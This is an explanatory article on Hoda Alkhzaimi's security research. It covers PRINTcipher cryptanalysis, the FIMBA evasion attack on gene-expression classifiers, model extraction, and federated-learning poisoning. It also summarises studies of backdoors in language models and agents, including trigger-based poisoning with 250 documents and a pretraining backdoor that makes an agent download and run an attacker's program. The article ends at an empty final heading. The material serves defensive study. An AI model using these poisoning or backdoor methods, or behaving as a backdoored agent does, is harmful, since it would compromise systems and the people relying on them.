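# Hoda Alkhzaimi on adversarial threats to AI systems and securing machine learning

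## Hoda Alkhzaimi's work and the main kinds of attack on machine learning

Hoda Alkhzaimi is an Emirati cryptologist at New York University Abu Dhabi. Most of her published research concerns ciphers and the devices that run them. A smaller, newer part, from 2023 and 2024, concerns the security of machine learning, in which a program learns a task from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on such programs and defences against them. Alkhzaimi also speaks on cybersecurity policy, including at the World Economic Forum.

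### Career and posts

Alkhzaimi earned a doctorate in cryptanalysis, the breaking of ciphers, at the Technical University of Denmark. Her 2016 thesis was titled *Cryptanalysis of Selected Block Ciphers*. In October 2016, NYU Abu Dhabi made her director of its Center for Cyber Security. The university's 2018 profile, *At the Forefront*, does not list machine learning among the center's main research areas, which include network security, digital forensics, trusted hardware, smart grids and cryptology.

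As of May 2026, NYU Abu Dhabi's faculty page, *Hoda Al Khzaimi*, listed her as research assistant professor, associate vice provost for research translation and entrepreneurship, and director of the center. A July 2026 World Economic Forum biography, also titled *Hoda Al Khzaimi*, includes the first two posts but not the directorship. The directorship is the least certain of the three because of this omission and because the faculty page repeats parts of the 2016 press release almost word for word.

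Alkhzaimi also founded EMARATSEC (Emerging Advanced Research Acceleration for Technologies, Security and Cryptology), a research center at the university. A World Economic Forum profile from April 2025 still listed her as its director. She had also co-chaired the Forum's Global Future Council for Cybersecurity, an expert advisory group, for more than six years, according to MIT Sloan ME's *Dr Hoda A Al Khzaimi*, a speaker biography online in January 2026. The Forum's own July 2026 text mentions council roles but does not name the councils. Such biographies deserve some caution. The Milken Institute's *Hoda Al Khzaimi*, from 2023, includes a notice that speakers write their own biographies and that the institute does not check them.

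### How a cryptanalyst reasons: the attack on PRINTcipher

A block cipher scrambles a fixed-size block of bits under a secret key, usually by repeating one simple round many times. PRINTcipher, proposed in 2010, was meant for circuits cheap enough for a manufacturer to print. Its smaller version takes 48-bit blocks and an 80-bit key and runs 48 rounds, all with the same key. The designers claimed it was secure against known attacks, and for a year the best attack broke less than half of the rounds. In *A Cryptanalysis of PRINTcipher* (2011), Gregor Leander, Mohamed Ahmed Abdelraheem, Alkhzaimi and Erik Zenner broke all 48 rounds for a fraction of the keys.

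Leander, Abdelraheem and colleagues (2011) shrank the cipher to 24 bits for their CRYPTO 2011 talk on *Cryptanalysis of PRINTCIPHER*, and the attack is easiest to follow on that version. Each round adds the key to the block, which flips every bit where the key has a 1. It then moves the bits around along fixed wiring, flips a few of them with a counter that changes each round, and passes each group of three bits through a small substitution table, the S-box.

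1. The attacker finds eight positions that the wiring moves only among themselves, two in each of four S-boxes.
2. The attacker asks for the encryption of a block with zeros in all eight.
3. Suppose the key also has zeros there. Adding it changes none of the eight bits, the wiring only shuffles zeros among the same places, and the counter acts elsewhere.
4. In this S-box, two zeros going in always give two zeros coming out in the same places, whatever the third bit is. The round therefore ends with the zeros where they began.
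5. The next round uses the same key, so the zeros survive that one too, and every round after it.

With such a key, the encrypted block always has zeros in the eight positions, which would happen by chance about once in 256 blocks with another key. A few encryptions are enough for the attacker to tell the two cases apart and learn eight bits of the key without trying any keys.

In general, a round can be written as E(x + k), where k is the key and + means bitwise addition, so anything added to itself vanishes. The attack needs a set of blocks U that is closed under addition (a subspace) and constants c and d such that E maps the shifted set U + c to U + d. If the key has the form k = u + c + d, with u in U, then adding it to U + d gives U + d + u + c + d, which is U + c, and E maps that back to U + d. Leander and colleagues named the method the invariant subspace attack because the round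 maps this set onto itself.

On the real 48-bit cipher, the pattern fixes 16 positions and constrains the part of the key that rearranges bits inside each group. That leaves 2⁵¹ weak keys. A second family of patterns brings the total to 2⁵² out of 2⁸⁰, or about one key in 268 million. An attacker can tell whether a key is weak from fewer than five chosen texts. Knowing that a key has the first form reduces the search from 2⁸⁰ possibilities to 2⁵¹. The attack recognises a weak key but does not recover the rest of it. Later work, such as *Full analysis of PRINTcipher with respect to invariant subspace attack*, added key recovery.

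Since only one key in 268 million is weak, a manufacturer could refuse to issue the weak ones. Ågren and Johansson (2011), in *Linear Cryptanalysis of PRINTcipher*, call this the obvious countermeasure, with only a small loss in the number of usable keys. They also found larger classes of weak keys, and an attack on 28 rounds that works for half of all keys. The weakness escaped notice because designers usually estimate an attack's chance of success by multiplying its chances in each round, so the product approaches zero as rounds are added. In PRINTcipher, the chance of one such attack is 2⁻¹⁶ for a weak key and zero for any other, so the average over all keys is wrong for every key. From the second round on, these chances stay the same however many rounds the designer adds. Measuring a model's security by its average accuracy has the same defect, because an attacker picks the inputs on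 which the model fails.

Spreading PRINTcipher's round counter over the last three S-boxes would have destroyed every pattern of this kind with no extra hardware, because each pattern fixes two of the same three bits near the end of the block. Machine learning has few such repairs. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, which sets out the standard vocabulary of the field for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) report that the most promising defences against altered inputs lower accuracy or require a good deal of computation. They add that cryptography often has formal proofs of security under stated conditions, while nobody has comparable proofs for the learning algorithms in wide use. This contrast is somewhat too favourable to cryptography. PRINTcipher had no such proof, and neither do the block ciphers in everyday use, which people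 trust because years of attacks have failed.

### Threat models and three kinds of attack

Calling a system "secure" has no definite meaning without a threat model, which describes what an attacker wants, knows and can do. For PRINTcipher, the attacker wants information about the key, knows the whole design except the key, and can obtain the encryption of a few chosen texts.

The NIST taxonomy, whose March 2025 edition was still current in December 2026, uses the same parts in its threat models for machine learning. Vassilev and colleagues sort attackers' aims into three groups: making a system unavailable or useless, forcing it to produce wrong outputs that suit the attacker (an integrity violation), and extracting confidential information about the model or its training data (a privacy compromise). For generative AI, which produces text or images, they add a fourth aim, getting around the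 developer's limits on use. An attacker's capabilities range from controlling the training data, the model's parameters or its source code to only submitting inputs and reading the outputs.

A made-up classifier shows how the main attacks differ. Suppose a hospital's model reads the activity of two genes, A and B, in a tissue sample and computes a score

s = 3A + B − 0.2.

The model reports cancer when s is above zero. The numbers 3, 1 and −0.2 are its parameters, which it learned from past samples with known diagnoses. A new sample with A = 0.2 and B = 0.1 has a score of 0.5, so the model correctly reports cancer.

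**Evasion** means changing the input to a trained model so that it gives a wrong answer. An attacker who can edit the sample's record lowers gene A from 0.2 to 0, so the score falls to −0.1 and the model reports no cancer. Changing gene B alone would require a drop of more than 0.5 to do the same. Real models read thousands of values, and an attacker can often spread the change across so many of them that no single value looks odd. Outside the laboratory, attackers often use cruder methods. Vassilev and colleagues describe a commercial detector of fraudulent web pages that had marked 4,600 samples as uncertain. Researchers found 100 evasion attempts among them, in which the attackers had only cropped, masked or blurred images.

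**Data poisoning** means corrupting the training data so that the model trained on it misbehaves. The attacker slips in training records with high A and the label "healthy", and leaves the patient's sample alone. When the hospital next trains the model, the model gives A less weight, say s = A + B − 0.4. The patient's unaltered sample now scores −0.1, and the model misses the cancer. This version harms many patients at once, and the hospital would probably notice the drop in accuracy. Targeted poisoning causes errors in only a few chosen cases. Backdoor poisoning trains the model to give the attacker's answer whenever a particular trigger appears in the input, so the attacker must tamper with both the training data and the later sample. In federated learning, where devices keep their data and send only model updates to a server that combines them, a dishonest participant can corrupt the updates.

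Poisoning is harder to carry out than evasion because the attacker must be able to influence the training process. The documented cases involve systems that kept learning from public input. Microsoft withdrew its Tay chatbot in 2016 after users corrupted it in less than a day, and attackers misled the malware-scanning service VirusTotal by submitting near-copies of one family of ransomware. A hospital that trains a model once on its own archive is at less risk than one that retrains it on records from outside clinics.

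**Model theft** means copying a model's parameters or behaviour without permission. NIST's taxonomy calls it model extraction and classifies it as a privacy compromise. If the hospital's system returns the score along with the diagnosis, three queries are enough to recover its parameters. Entering A = 0, B = 0 returns −0.2, which is the constant. Entering A = 1, B = 0 returns 2.8, so the weight on A is 3. Entering A = 0, B = 1 returns 0.8, so the weight on B is 1. Large neural networks are much harder to copy. Vassilev and colleagues report that exact extraction is impossible and that even building a functionally equivalent copy is computationally prohibitive. But an attacker may settle for a copy that performs about as well, or may avoid queries altogether by breaking into the server or by measuring the power use or timing of the device that runs the model, which are known as side channels.

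Theft also makes the other attacks easier. An attacker who has copied the hospital's three numbers can work out at home which gene to alter and by how much, then submit one altered sample.

### Black-box and white-box access

That last step turns a black-box attacker into a white-box one. A black-box attack uses a model's outputs but not its parameters or gradients. A white-box attack uses those too. Gradients show how the score would change if an input value changed slightly. In the example, a white-box attacker can read the 3 and target gene A directly, while a black-box attacker has to change each gene slightly in turn and observe the score.

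Attacks are much easier when the system returns a score, because the attacker can estimate gradients by making small changes to the input. If the system returns only "cancer" or "no cancer", the attacker has to trace the boundary where the answer flips. Even so, according to Vassilev and colleagues, recent methods typically succeed with fewer than 1,000 queries. An attacker can also use few queries or none by training a substitute model, building the altered input against that, and relying on the tendency of different models to make the same mistakes.

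White-box attackers are rare in practice, and researchers study them mainly to test defences against the worst case. Cryptanalysts similarly assume that the design is public and only the key is secret. The white-box assumption goes further by giving the attacker the model's parameters too.

Researchers define "black-box" differently. In a NIST report, Vassilev and colleagues reserve the term for attackers with little or no knowledge of the system, and use "gray-box" for those with partial knowledge, such as data similar to the training data. Skovorodnikov and AlKhzaimi (2024), in *FIMBA*, call their attack on genomics models black-box because it needs no gradients, although it assumes access to the dataset. That is closer to gray-box in NIST's terms, so a reader who relies on the label will underestimate what the attacker needs.

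### The public record

The CSAuthors bibliography *Hoda Alkhzaimi* lists 18 works from 2011 to 2024. Only a small share of them are about attacking or defending machine learning.

| Subject | Works | Years | Matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ciphers and hash functions | 8 | 2011–2017 | PRINTcipher, the SIMON ciphers, Keccak, the doctoral thesis |
| Devices and networks | 5 | 2019–2024 | Leakage from the SPARX cipher, aircraft messages, connected sensors |
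| Machine learning as a tool | 2 | 2023–2024 | Deep learning for side-channel analysis, cloud data security |
| Attacks on or defences of machine learning | 3 | 2023–2024 | The genomics attack, two papers on federated learning |

The two works in the third row are easy to mistake for studies of attacks on machine learning because their titles include "deep learning" or "machine learning". In the side-channel paper, the analyst uses a learning system to attack a cryptographic device.

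The bibliography ends in 2024, and no machine-learning security paper by Alkhzaimi from 2025 or 2026 has been found. Searching is difficult because the name appears as Alkhzaimi, Al Khzaimi and AlKhzaimi, the CRYPTO slides have "Huda", and the Milken Institute's *Hoda Al Khzaimi* also uses "Al Khazimi". The only 2025 article on Alkhzaimi's World Economic Forum author page, dated 9 October, is about the cyber resilience of satellites.

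The sources for Alkhzaimi's spoken views on AI are one long transcript of a panel in Davos and a short video summary. The statement in the 2016 press release is about the center's plans and does not mention machine learning.

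## Altered inputs and forged data: the attack on genomics models

Alkhzaimi's main paper on attacking machine learning is about models that diagnose patients from gene activity, like the made-up hospital model above. In the paper, published in January 2024, Skovorodnikov and Alkhzaimi describe the Feature Importance Black-Box Attack (FIMBA), an evasion attack in which an attacker changes a patient's gene readings so that a trained model gets the diagnosis wrong. A shorter part of the paper is about forging records for data poisoning.

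### Two datasets and five models

The first dataset has 18,673 tissue samples, 10,506 of them cancerous. Its core is The Cancer Genome Atlas, a large public archive. Because the archive has few healthy samples, Skovorodnikov and AlKhzaimi added two more collections, including one of normal tissue. Of about 60,000 genes, they kept the 2,881 whose activity varies most. The second dataset has 50,000 lung cells with 2,000 gene readings each. The researchers drew these cells at random from 116,314 that another team had taken at autopsy from 19 people who died with COVID-19 and seven controls. The models had to tell whether a cell came from a COVID-19 patient. The researchers scaled all readings to between −1 and 1, trained the models on 67% of each dataset and tested them on the rest.

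Two of the five models, a random forest and XGBoost, combine about 100 decision trees, each a chain of tests such as whether gene A is above 0.3. The other three (a convolutional network, a ResNet and a vision transformer) are neural networks developed for images. To use them, the researchers arranged each list of genes in a near-square grid and treated the grid as an image.

The 50,000 cells in the COVID-19 experiment come from 26 people, about 1,900 cells each. The paper's appendix describes the random draw but no step that keeps each person's cells together, so nearly everyone's cells probably ended up in both the training set and the test set. A model can then do well partly by recognising people it has already seen, so its accuracy before the attack is weak evidence of how it would do on a new patient.

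### How the attack works

1. The attacker lists the samples that the model already gets wrong. A false negative is a diseased sample that the model calls healthy, and a false positive is the reverse.
2. For the sample under attack, the attacker finds the most similar of these errors. The distance between two samples v and w is (Σ|vᵢ − wᵢ|ᵖ)^(1/p), which for p = 2 is ordinary straight-line distance with one dimension per gene.
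3. The attacker ranks the genes by their influence on the model, using a method called SHAP.
4. The attacker moves the top-ranked genes towards their values in the chosen error and leaves the others alone.

SHAP divides a model's prediction among its inputs by a rule from game theory for sharing a team's winnings among the players. Start from an average sample and fill in the real readings one gene at a time. A gene's share is the amount by which the score moves when its reading goes in. That can depend on which genes went in earlier, so the method averages over every possible order:

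φⱼ = Σ [|S|! (m − |S| − 1)! / m!] × [f(S ∪ {j}) − f(S)]

Here m is the number of genes, the sum runs over every set S of genes that leaves out gene j, and f(S) is the expected score when only the readings in S are known. (The paper prints the second bracket differently, apparently by mistake.) In the hospital model, s = 3A + B − 0.2, suppose the average patient has A = 0 and B = 0. The average score is then −0.2, and the sample with A = 0.2 and B = 0.1 scores 0.5. Filling in A accounts for 0.6 of the difference and filling in B for 0.1, so A ranks first. With thousands of genes there are too many orders to try, so software estimates the shares from many queries to the model. Skovorodnikov and AlKhzaimi found that one ranking made from ten samples worked about as well as a separate ranking for each sample.

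The last step is interpolation. Suppose a top-ranked gene has a value of 0.2 in the patient's sample and 0.8 in the chosen error. The formula a + i(b − a)/(n − 1), with a = 0.2, b = 0.8 and n = 10, gives ten evenly spaced values from 0.2 to 0.8 as i runs from 0 to 9. The researchers use the value at i = n − 1, which is 0.8, so the attacker is simply copying gene values from the other sample into the patient's record. The intermediate values are useful only for a weaker attack.

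If the attacker copies every gene, the attack cannot fail, because the patient's record becomes one that the model already misclassifies. The attack is therefore better judged by how few genes it needs to copy. It also cannot have had many errors to copy from. On the cancer data, each model still classified over 99% of samples correctly after the weakest rival attack, which leaves at most about 50 errors in a test set of some 6,200. Many altered records would therefore come to resemble the same few real ones, and a defender could check for that, though the researchers did not.

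### How much has to change

Altering any single gene did little damage. In tests on 1,000 samples, errors rose steeply only after the attacker had altered about 400 genes, though the exact point varied by dataset. Those 400 genes account for 14% of the readings in a cancer record and 20% in a COVID-19 record. The paper's conclusion refers to "small data perturbations", which is hard to accept when a fifth of a COVID-19 record has been replaced with another sample's values.

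The accuracy of the two tree-based models levelled off at 500 to 600 altered genes on the cancer data and 800 to 1,250 on the COVID-19 data, while the neural networks' accuracy kept falling. Fievet, Broséus and colleagues (2025), in *adverSCarial*, saw the same plateau in their attacks on single-cell classifiers. They explain that once a reading has crossed a tree's threshold, pushing it further has no effect.

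Their results also suggest that the high gene count depends heavily on the type of model. By switching on one gene, ICAM1, they made a classifier that relies on known marker genes mistake a group of immune cells for cells of the blood vessel lining. No single-gene change fooled their random forest, and fooling it about one group of cells took changes to 290 genes. Models that spread their decision over nearly all inputs, as FIMBA's targets do, are harder to fool with a few edits.

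### How well the changes hide

Two thousand gene readings are too many to inspect by eye, so Skovorodnikov and AlKhzaimi used the structural similarity index (SSIM), a score from image processing, to measure how well the alterations were hidden. SSIM compares two pictures by their average brightness, their contrast and how closely their patterns vary together, and identical pictures score 1. The researchers joined all the samples into one long signal and computed its frequency spectrum, a common way to look for tampering in images. They then compared the spectra of the original and altered data.

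On the cancer data, FIMBA scored about 0.9 for all five models, while giving randomly chosen genes uniform random values between −1 and 1 scored about 0.004. The gap is less impressive than it looks because almost any sensible attack would beat random values, which look nothing like gene activity, whereas FIMBA copies real readings.

The scores for whole datasets also obscure bad cases. For false negatives, the sick patients whom a model misses, FIMBA's score on the cancer data ranged from 0.35 to 0.71. For the random forest on the COVID-19 data, it was 0.095, compared with 0.75 for the whole dataset. A spectral check aimed at these records might well catch the attack where it does the most harm.

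The researchers also ran four established attacks. Two are white-box attacks. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) shifts every reading one step in the direction that raises the model's error, and Auto-PGD takes many steps, adjusting their size as it goes. The other two are black-box attacks. Zeroth-order optimisation (ZOO) estimates gradients from a model's outputs, and a pixel attack changes only a few readings. The table gives the range across the three neural networks.

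| Attack | Accuracy left, cancer | SSIM, cancer | Accuracy left, COVID-19 | SSIM, COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FIMBA | shown only as a graph | 0.89–0.91 | shown only as a graph | 0.84–0.99 |
| Auto-PGD | 0.1–12% | 0.96–0.99 | 0.1–32% | 0.68 |
| FGSM | 0.1–19% | 0.85–0.89 | 0.1–0.2% | 0.33–0.43 |
| ZOO | 99% or more | 0.999 | 78–92% | 0.998 |
| Pixel attack | about 99% | 0.999 | 90–99% | 0.998 |

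Skovorodnikov and AlKhzaimi left FIMBA's own accuracy figures out of their comparison table, so readers have to estimate them from curves elsewhere in the paper. On the cancer data, Auto-PGD stayed closer to the original than FIMBA did. Auto-PGD was almost certainly stronger there too, since it left two of the three networks with almost no correct answers, and the researchers claim only that FIMBA did more damage than the other black-box attacks. On the COVID-19 data, FIMBA stayed much closer to the original than either white-box attack.

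That advantage may come from the settings. The researchers let FGSM and Auto-PGD move each reading by up to 0.5, a quarter of the range, and a smaller limit would have raised their similarity scores. ZOO and the pixel attack barely changed the data and so barely changed the answers. A fair comparison would measure the damage each attack does at the same similarity.

### What the attacker needs

FIMBA needs a lot of access and information for a black-box attack. The attacker must have the dataset, many queries to the model to compute the SHAP ranking, and a list of the model's errors, which requires knowing the true diagnoses. The attacker also needs write access to the patient's record, and someone who can change 400 readings there could perhaps change the diagnosis instead.

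In an appendix, the researchers test a version of the attack that doesn't require known errors. The attacker queries the model until it gives two samples opposite labels, then copies genes from one into the other. This also worked, especially against XGBoost, but success doesn't necessarily reveal a flaw in the model. If an attacker copies hundreds of genes from a healthy sample into a cancer record, the record describes largely healthy tissue. A model that labels it healthy is classifying the data correctly, and any doctor would be misled in the same way. This objection is weaker when the attacker copies from a false negative, because those readings come from a real tumour.

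*Cellular State Transformations using Generative Adversarial Networks* (2019) has a similar difficulty. Its attacks on classifiers of gene activity almost always succeeded, and the altered genes followed real biological differences between tissues. The researchers treated this as a way to study biology. The paper predates FIMBA by more than four years. *Adversarial training improves model interpretability in single-cell RNA-seq analysis*, which uses gradient-based attacks, predates FIMBA by a few months. Skovorodnikov and AlKhzaimi claim to be first with black-box attacks on gene-expression data, and neither paper clearly contradicts that claim.

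One outside group, Luo, Qiu and colleagues (2025), has tested FIMBA. In *GenoArmory*, they ran four attacks on five large models that read DNA sequences. FIMBA was the weakest, removing 37% of the models' accuracy on average. A white-box attack related to Auto-PGD removed 39%, and two attacks borrowed from language research, TextFooler and BertAttack, removed 95% and 99%. Luo and colleagues suggest that limits in the released code may explain FIMBA's weak result. The test also suits FIMBA badly, because a gene's activity can move gradually from 0.2 to 0.8, while there is nothing halfway between the DNA letters A and T. The test shows that FIMBA does not carry over well to DNA models, but it doesn't measure how well FIMBA works on gene activity.

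### Forged records and real poisoning

For poisoning, Skovorodnikov and AlKhzaimi trained a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses each record into a code of 500 numbers and rebuilds the record from it. They moved the code of one sample towards that of a misclassified sample and decoded the result. This method produced 1,000 forged records in about 44 seconds. The forgeries were only moderately faithful, with an SSIM of 0.55 for the cancer data and 0.41 for the COVID-19 data, computed this time on the gene readings themselves.

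The researchers present the method as a way around limited access to data, but the autoencoder has to learn from real records. More importantly, they don't report training any model on the forged records. They showed that an attacker can make such records quickly, but not whether the records would damage a model or how many it would take.

Others have measured this for language models. In October 2025, a team from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute published *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025), the largest such experiment up to then. The team trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then several hundred random tokens (words or pieces of words), to create a backdoor that makes the model produce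 gibberish.

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest, 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training data. This contradicts the usual assumption that an attacker must control a fixed share of the data, which would make large models safer. The assumption likely fails because clean documents do not contain the trigger, so adding more of them gives the model no examples that contradict the backdoor.

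Gibberish is a mild harm, and Souly and colleagues did not check whether the backdoor survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In its account of the study, Anthropic adds that an attacker's main difficulty is getting a chosen page into the training data.

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, October 2026) tested whether a backdoor planted in pretraining survives later training. The researchers trained models of up to 4 billion parameters on a poisoned corpus, then used only clean data to turn them into agents that run commands on a computer. The backdoor made the agent download and run the attacker's program. When the poison was 0.1% of the corpus and the trigger was an ordinary-looking file path, for 93% of test requests the largest model ran the program at least once in 32 attempts. It behaved normally on ordinary requests and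 matched a clean model on tests of ability.

But 0.1% of that corpus is about half a million documents. In a single training run with 2,500 poisoned documents and a rare string as the trigger, the attack worked on only 1.4% of requests. Backdoors do survive clean training, but the figure of 250 documents applies to a much simpler behaviour than taking over a computer.

Koilakos, Mouratidis and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Poisoning the Genome*, trained two DNA models on poisoned sequences so that a short trigger sequence made them produce a fixed, meaningless continuation. No backdoor worked when poisoned sequences made up less than about 0.35% of the training data, but five of the six combinations of model and trigger were close to full strength by 1%. They added most of the poison late in training, which favours the attacker, and did not test whether a fixed number of poisoned sequences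 would be enough for larger datasets.

The sixth combination failed because its trigger ended in ATATAT, which that model processes as a single unit and which occurs about 31 million times in the training data. About 27,000 poisoned examples could not outweigh what the model had learned from the natural ones. This fits the explanation for the 250 documents, that a backdoor takes few poisoned examples when the model learns nothing about the trigger from the clean data.

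Koilakos and colleagues also attacked a classifier closer to FIMBA's targets, one that predicts whether a mutation disables the cancer-risk gene BRCA1. They swapped the "harmful" and "harmless" labels for mutations in one region of the gene. They then measured the chance that the classifier ranks a random harmful mutation above a random harmless one, where 0.5 is guessing. For that region, it fell from 0.85 to 0.42, so the classifier had learned the labels backwards. Crude mislabelling like this requires far more control over the data than a backdoor does. The drop to 0.42 took false labels on every mutation in the region, nearly half of the training set. When only a tenth of the region's labels were swapped, the figure fell only to 0.83.

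### Do the defences hold?

Skovorodnikov and AlKhzaimi suggest that developers study how the complexity of a dataset affects a model's vulnerability. They also suggest that developers attack their own models before release to find weak spots, then repair these through adversarial training (training on altered samples with the correct labels) or add a separate detector. They advise care in adapting defences from image recognition, because gene data has a different structure. They did not test any of these suggestions as a defence against FIMBA.

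Later evidence on adversarial training is mixed. *Exploring Adversarial Robustness in Classification tasks using DNA Language Models* (2024) reports that it made models more robust and sometimes more accurate, though only on one task, classifying genes for antibiotic resistance. After Luo and colleagues trained their five models on samples altered by TextFooler, one of them, HyenaDNA, kept 84% of its accuracy under TextFooler, up from 12%, but still less than 1% under BertAttack. The best defence they tried against BertAttack preserved 22% of one model's accuracy and no more than 7% for the other four. A hospital that trains its model against FIMBA should therefore expect protection against FIMBA but perhaps little against other attacks.

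The obvious defence against poisoning is to filter the training data, but well-disguised poison gets through. *Adjustable Text-Guided Backdoor Attacks with Natural-Word Triggers on Multimodal Pretrained Models* (2026) describes a filter for a model that combines images and text. The filter measures how unusual each sample is, but poisoned and clean samples got largely the same scores because the trigger was a common word and the planted answer fitted it. Hu and colleagues found that poison written as ordinary prose, such as a note in a software log, worked far better than poison laid out as a conversation. It is also harder to spot. Forged gene records would be even harder to spot, since nobody can tell by reading them whether they make sense.

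Further training on clean data slowly weakened one of the backdoors that Souly and colleagues planted, but the backdoors planted by Hu and colleagues survived a full course of such training. Searching the finished model for a trigger is more promising. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) reports that a defender with full access to a language model can reconstruct a planted trigger even when it consists of several strings that must all appear together. The method became unreliable at nine strings and mostly failed at ten. Most hospitals that buy a diagnostic model would not have the full access it requires.

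Hu and colleagues conclude that the practical defence is to monitor an agent's actions and block dangerous commands before they run. That does not help with a diagnostic model, whose only action is to return a label that looks like any other. For such models, Koilakos and colleagues recommend tracking the origin of every training record and checking that nobody has altered it. Their BRCA1 result also supports testing a model on each region or patient group separately. When the score for the poisoned region fell to 0.42, the overall score was still 0.66, which a hospital could easily have attributed to noisy data.

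## Untrusted and leaking devices: federated learning, side channels and model theft

In the poisoning experiments on gene classifiers and language models, the assumed attacker slips bad records into data that one developer collects. Federated learning lets attackers interfere more directly, because training runs on devices the developer does not control.

In each round, a server sends the model's current weights to a group of devices and, in the simplest case, averages the new weights that they return. The server cannot check the data used to compute them. Suppose 20 hospitals train the made-up cancer model together, and 19 of them return a weight of 3 for gene A. An attacker who controls the twentieth returns −57. The average is (19 × 3 − 57)/20 = 0, so gene A no longer affects the shared model's predictions at any of the 20 hospitals.

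A weight of −57 is easy to spot, so a careful attacker would return plausible weights that shift the average a little each round, or train on mislabelled records.

### Pairing devices and servers by trust

Alkhzaimi co-wrote two papers on keeping dishonest devices out of federated learning. Wehbi, Abdel Wahab and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Mutual Trust-Based Matching For Federated Learning Client Selection*, proposed that servers and devices in a smart city choose each other based on trust. *Enhancing Mutual Trustworthiness in Federated Learning for Data-Rich Smart Cities* developed the scheme, first as a preprint (Wehbi, Arisdakessian and colleagues, 2024) and then in the *IEEE Internet of Things Journal* (Wehbi, Arisdakessian and colleagues, 2025). Alkhzaimi's co-authors on this longer paper are Osama Wehbi, Sarhad Arisdakessian, Mohsen Guizani, Omar Abdel Wahab, Azzam Mourad, Hadi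 Otrok and Bassem Ouni. Several of them had already published the scheme's main parts without Alkhzaimi. The neighbours' recommendations appeared in 2020, and the matching and the outlier test in 2022.

The server rates a device by how much memory, processor time and bandwidth it uses during training. It compares this with the average use of devices that did similar training before, using the quartiles Q1 and Q3, which mark off the lowest and highest quarter of the figures. Normal use lies between Q1 − 1.5(Q3 − Q1) and Q3 + 1.5(Q3 − Q1). If the quartiles for memory are 40 and 60 megabytes, the difference is 20, so normal use runs from 10 to 90 megabytes.

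In the 2024 preprint, the formula for the lower limit has a plus sign instead of a minus. That would put the limit at 70, and about three quarters of the comparison devices would count as using too little memory. The scoring rule has a similar error. It gives 0.75 (90/120) to a device whose excessive readings average 120, but 0 to a device with no abnormal readings. Since high scores give devices priority, those with no abnormal readings would rank last. The researchers presumably used different rules in their simulation, because it could hardly have worked with these.

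Devices rate servers by reputation. When an unfamiliar server appears, a device asks its neighbours, and each neighbour predicts whether the server is trustworthy from its own past dealings, using traits such as region. In the worked example, the "new" server already accounts for five of the ten past records. With a truly new server, the neighbours would have little evidence except region, which is a poor indicator of honesty.

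The device then combines the answers, giving each neighbour's vote a weight equal to that neighbour's credibility and counting the rest as "don't know". Suppose a neighbour with credibility 0.8 votes for the server and one with credibility 0.6 votes against it. "Trustworthy" gets 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32, "untrustworthy" gets 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12, and 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08 stays undecided. The remaining 0.48 represents the contradiction between the two votes. The standard version of this method, known as Dempster-Shafer, discards it and divides the other figures by 0.52 so they add up to 1. The device gets 0.62 for "trustworthy" and 0.23 for "untrustworthy", and accepts the server.

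Afterwards, a neighbour that voted with the outcome gains the larger of these two figures in credibility, up to a maximum of 1, and a neighbour that voted against it loses the smaller. The first neighbour rises from 0.8 to 1, and the second falls from 0.6 to 0.37. Because rewards are larger than penalties, a group of colluding devices that outvotes the honest ones would soon have full credibility. Wehbi and colleagues leave collusion to future work.

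The last step matches devices with servers. Each device applies to the server it trusts most. A server accepts applicants until it has enough, then drops its lowest-ranked device whenever a higher-ranked one applies. The aim is a stable matching, in which no server and device would both prefer each other to their current partners.

### What the simulation measured

Wehbi and colleagues simulated 100 rounds of training with 200 devices and two servers, each of which needed 20 devices per round. Each device held 100 to 250 small images from only three or four of ten classes, to mimic the narrow samples that real devices tend to hold. The images showed handwritten digits or, in a second dataset, clothing. They compared their method only with random selection of devices, which the original form of federated learning uses.

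| Measure | Trust matching | Random selection |
|---|---|---|
| Final accuracy, clothing | 84.7% | more than 38% behind |
| Final accuracy, digits | 75.7% and 77.7% | more than 33% behind |
| Accuracy on digits when 80% of devices are untrustworthy | about 72% | nearly 10% |
| Untrustworthy devices among the 20 chosen, same setting | 2.68 | 16.06 |

In the harshest setting, random selection led to 10% accuracy, which is no better than guessing among ten classes. Trust matching did much better, but it still gave 13% of the 40 places to untrustworthy devices, even though there were 40 trustworthy devices available.

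Random selection is a weak baseline because it does nothing to keep attackers out. The researchers review several defences that do, but they did not test their scheme against any of them. More seriously, they never specify what the untrustworthy devices do. If the simulation gave those devices abnormal memory or processor use, the outlier test succeeded because the researchers had built in the abnormality it detects.

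### Checking the updates themselves

Training on false labels takes the same calculations as training on true ones. A compromised device that labels every tumour healthy therefore uses as much memory, processor time and bandwidth as an uncompromised device, and passes the outlier test. An attacker who controls the device can also falsify its memory and processor figures if the server relies on the device to report them.

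The test can catch a device that returns made-up weights without training. It may also exclude honest devices with old hardware, in which case the model would not learn from their data. In the simulation, the fastest processors were 20 times as fast as the slowest.

A server can get more information by examining what the devices send back. In FLTrust, one of the methods that Wehbi and colleagues review, the server uses a small trusted dataset to score every device's update in every round. It trains on that data and compares the direction of its own update, g, with that of the device's update, h. The measure is the cosine of the angle between them, g·h/(|g||h|), which is 1 when the directions are the same and negative when they are broadly opposite.

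Suppose the server's training raises the weight on gene A by 0.3 and the weight on gene B by 0.1. An honest hospital's update of +0.2 and +0.1 has a cosine of 0.99 with the server's update. An attacker's update of −0.3 and +0.1 has a cosine of −0.8, so the server ignores it. FLTrust also rescales every update to the length of the server's, so no single device can dominate the average with a number like −57.

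This would catch many mislabelling devices that the resource test misses, but a backdoor is harder to detect because most of the update can point the same way as honest ones. Honest updates also differ widely when each device holds only a few classes, and the server's trusted data has to represent all of them. A server that reads individual updates may also learn something about the private data behind them, so FLOD, another method in the review, compares updates under encryption.

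Resource checks still have some use before a device's first round, when the server has no updates to compare. They are poorly suited to be the main defence against poisoning because they measure a device's resources rather than the updates it sends.

### Reading a key from power use

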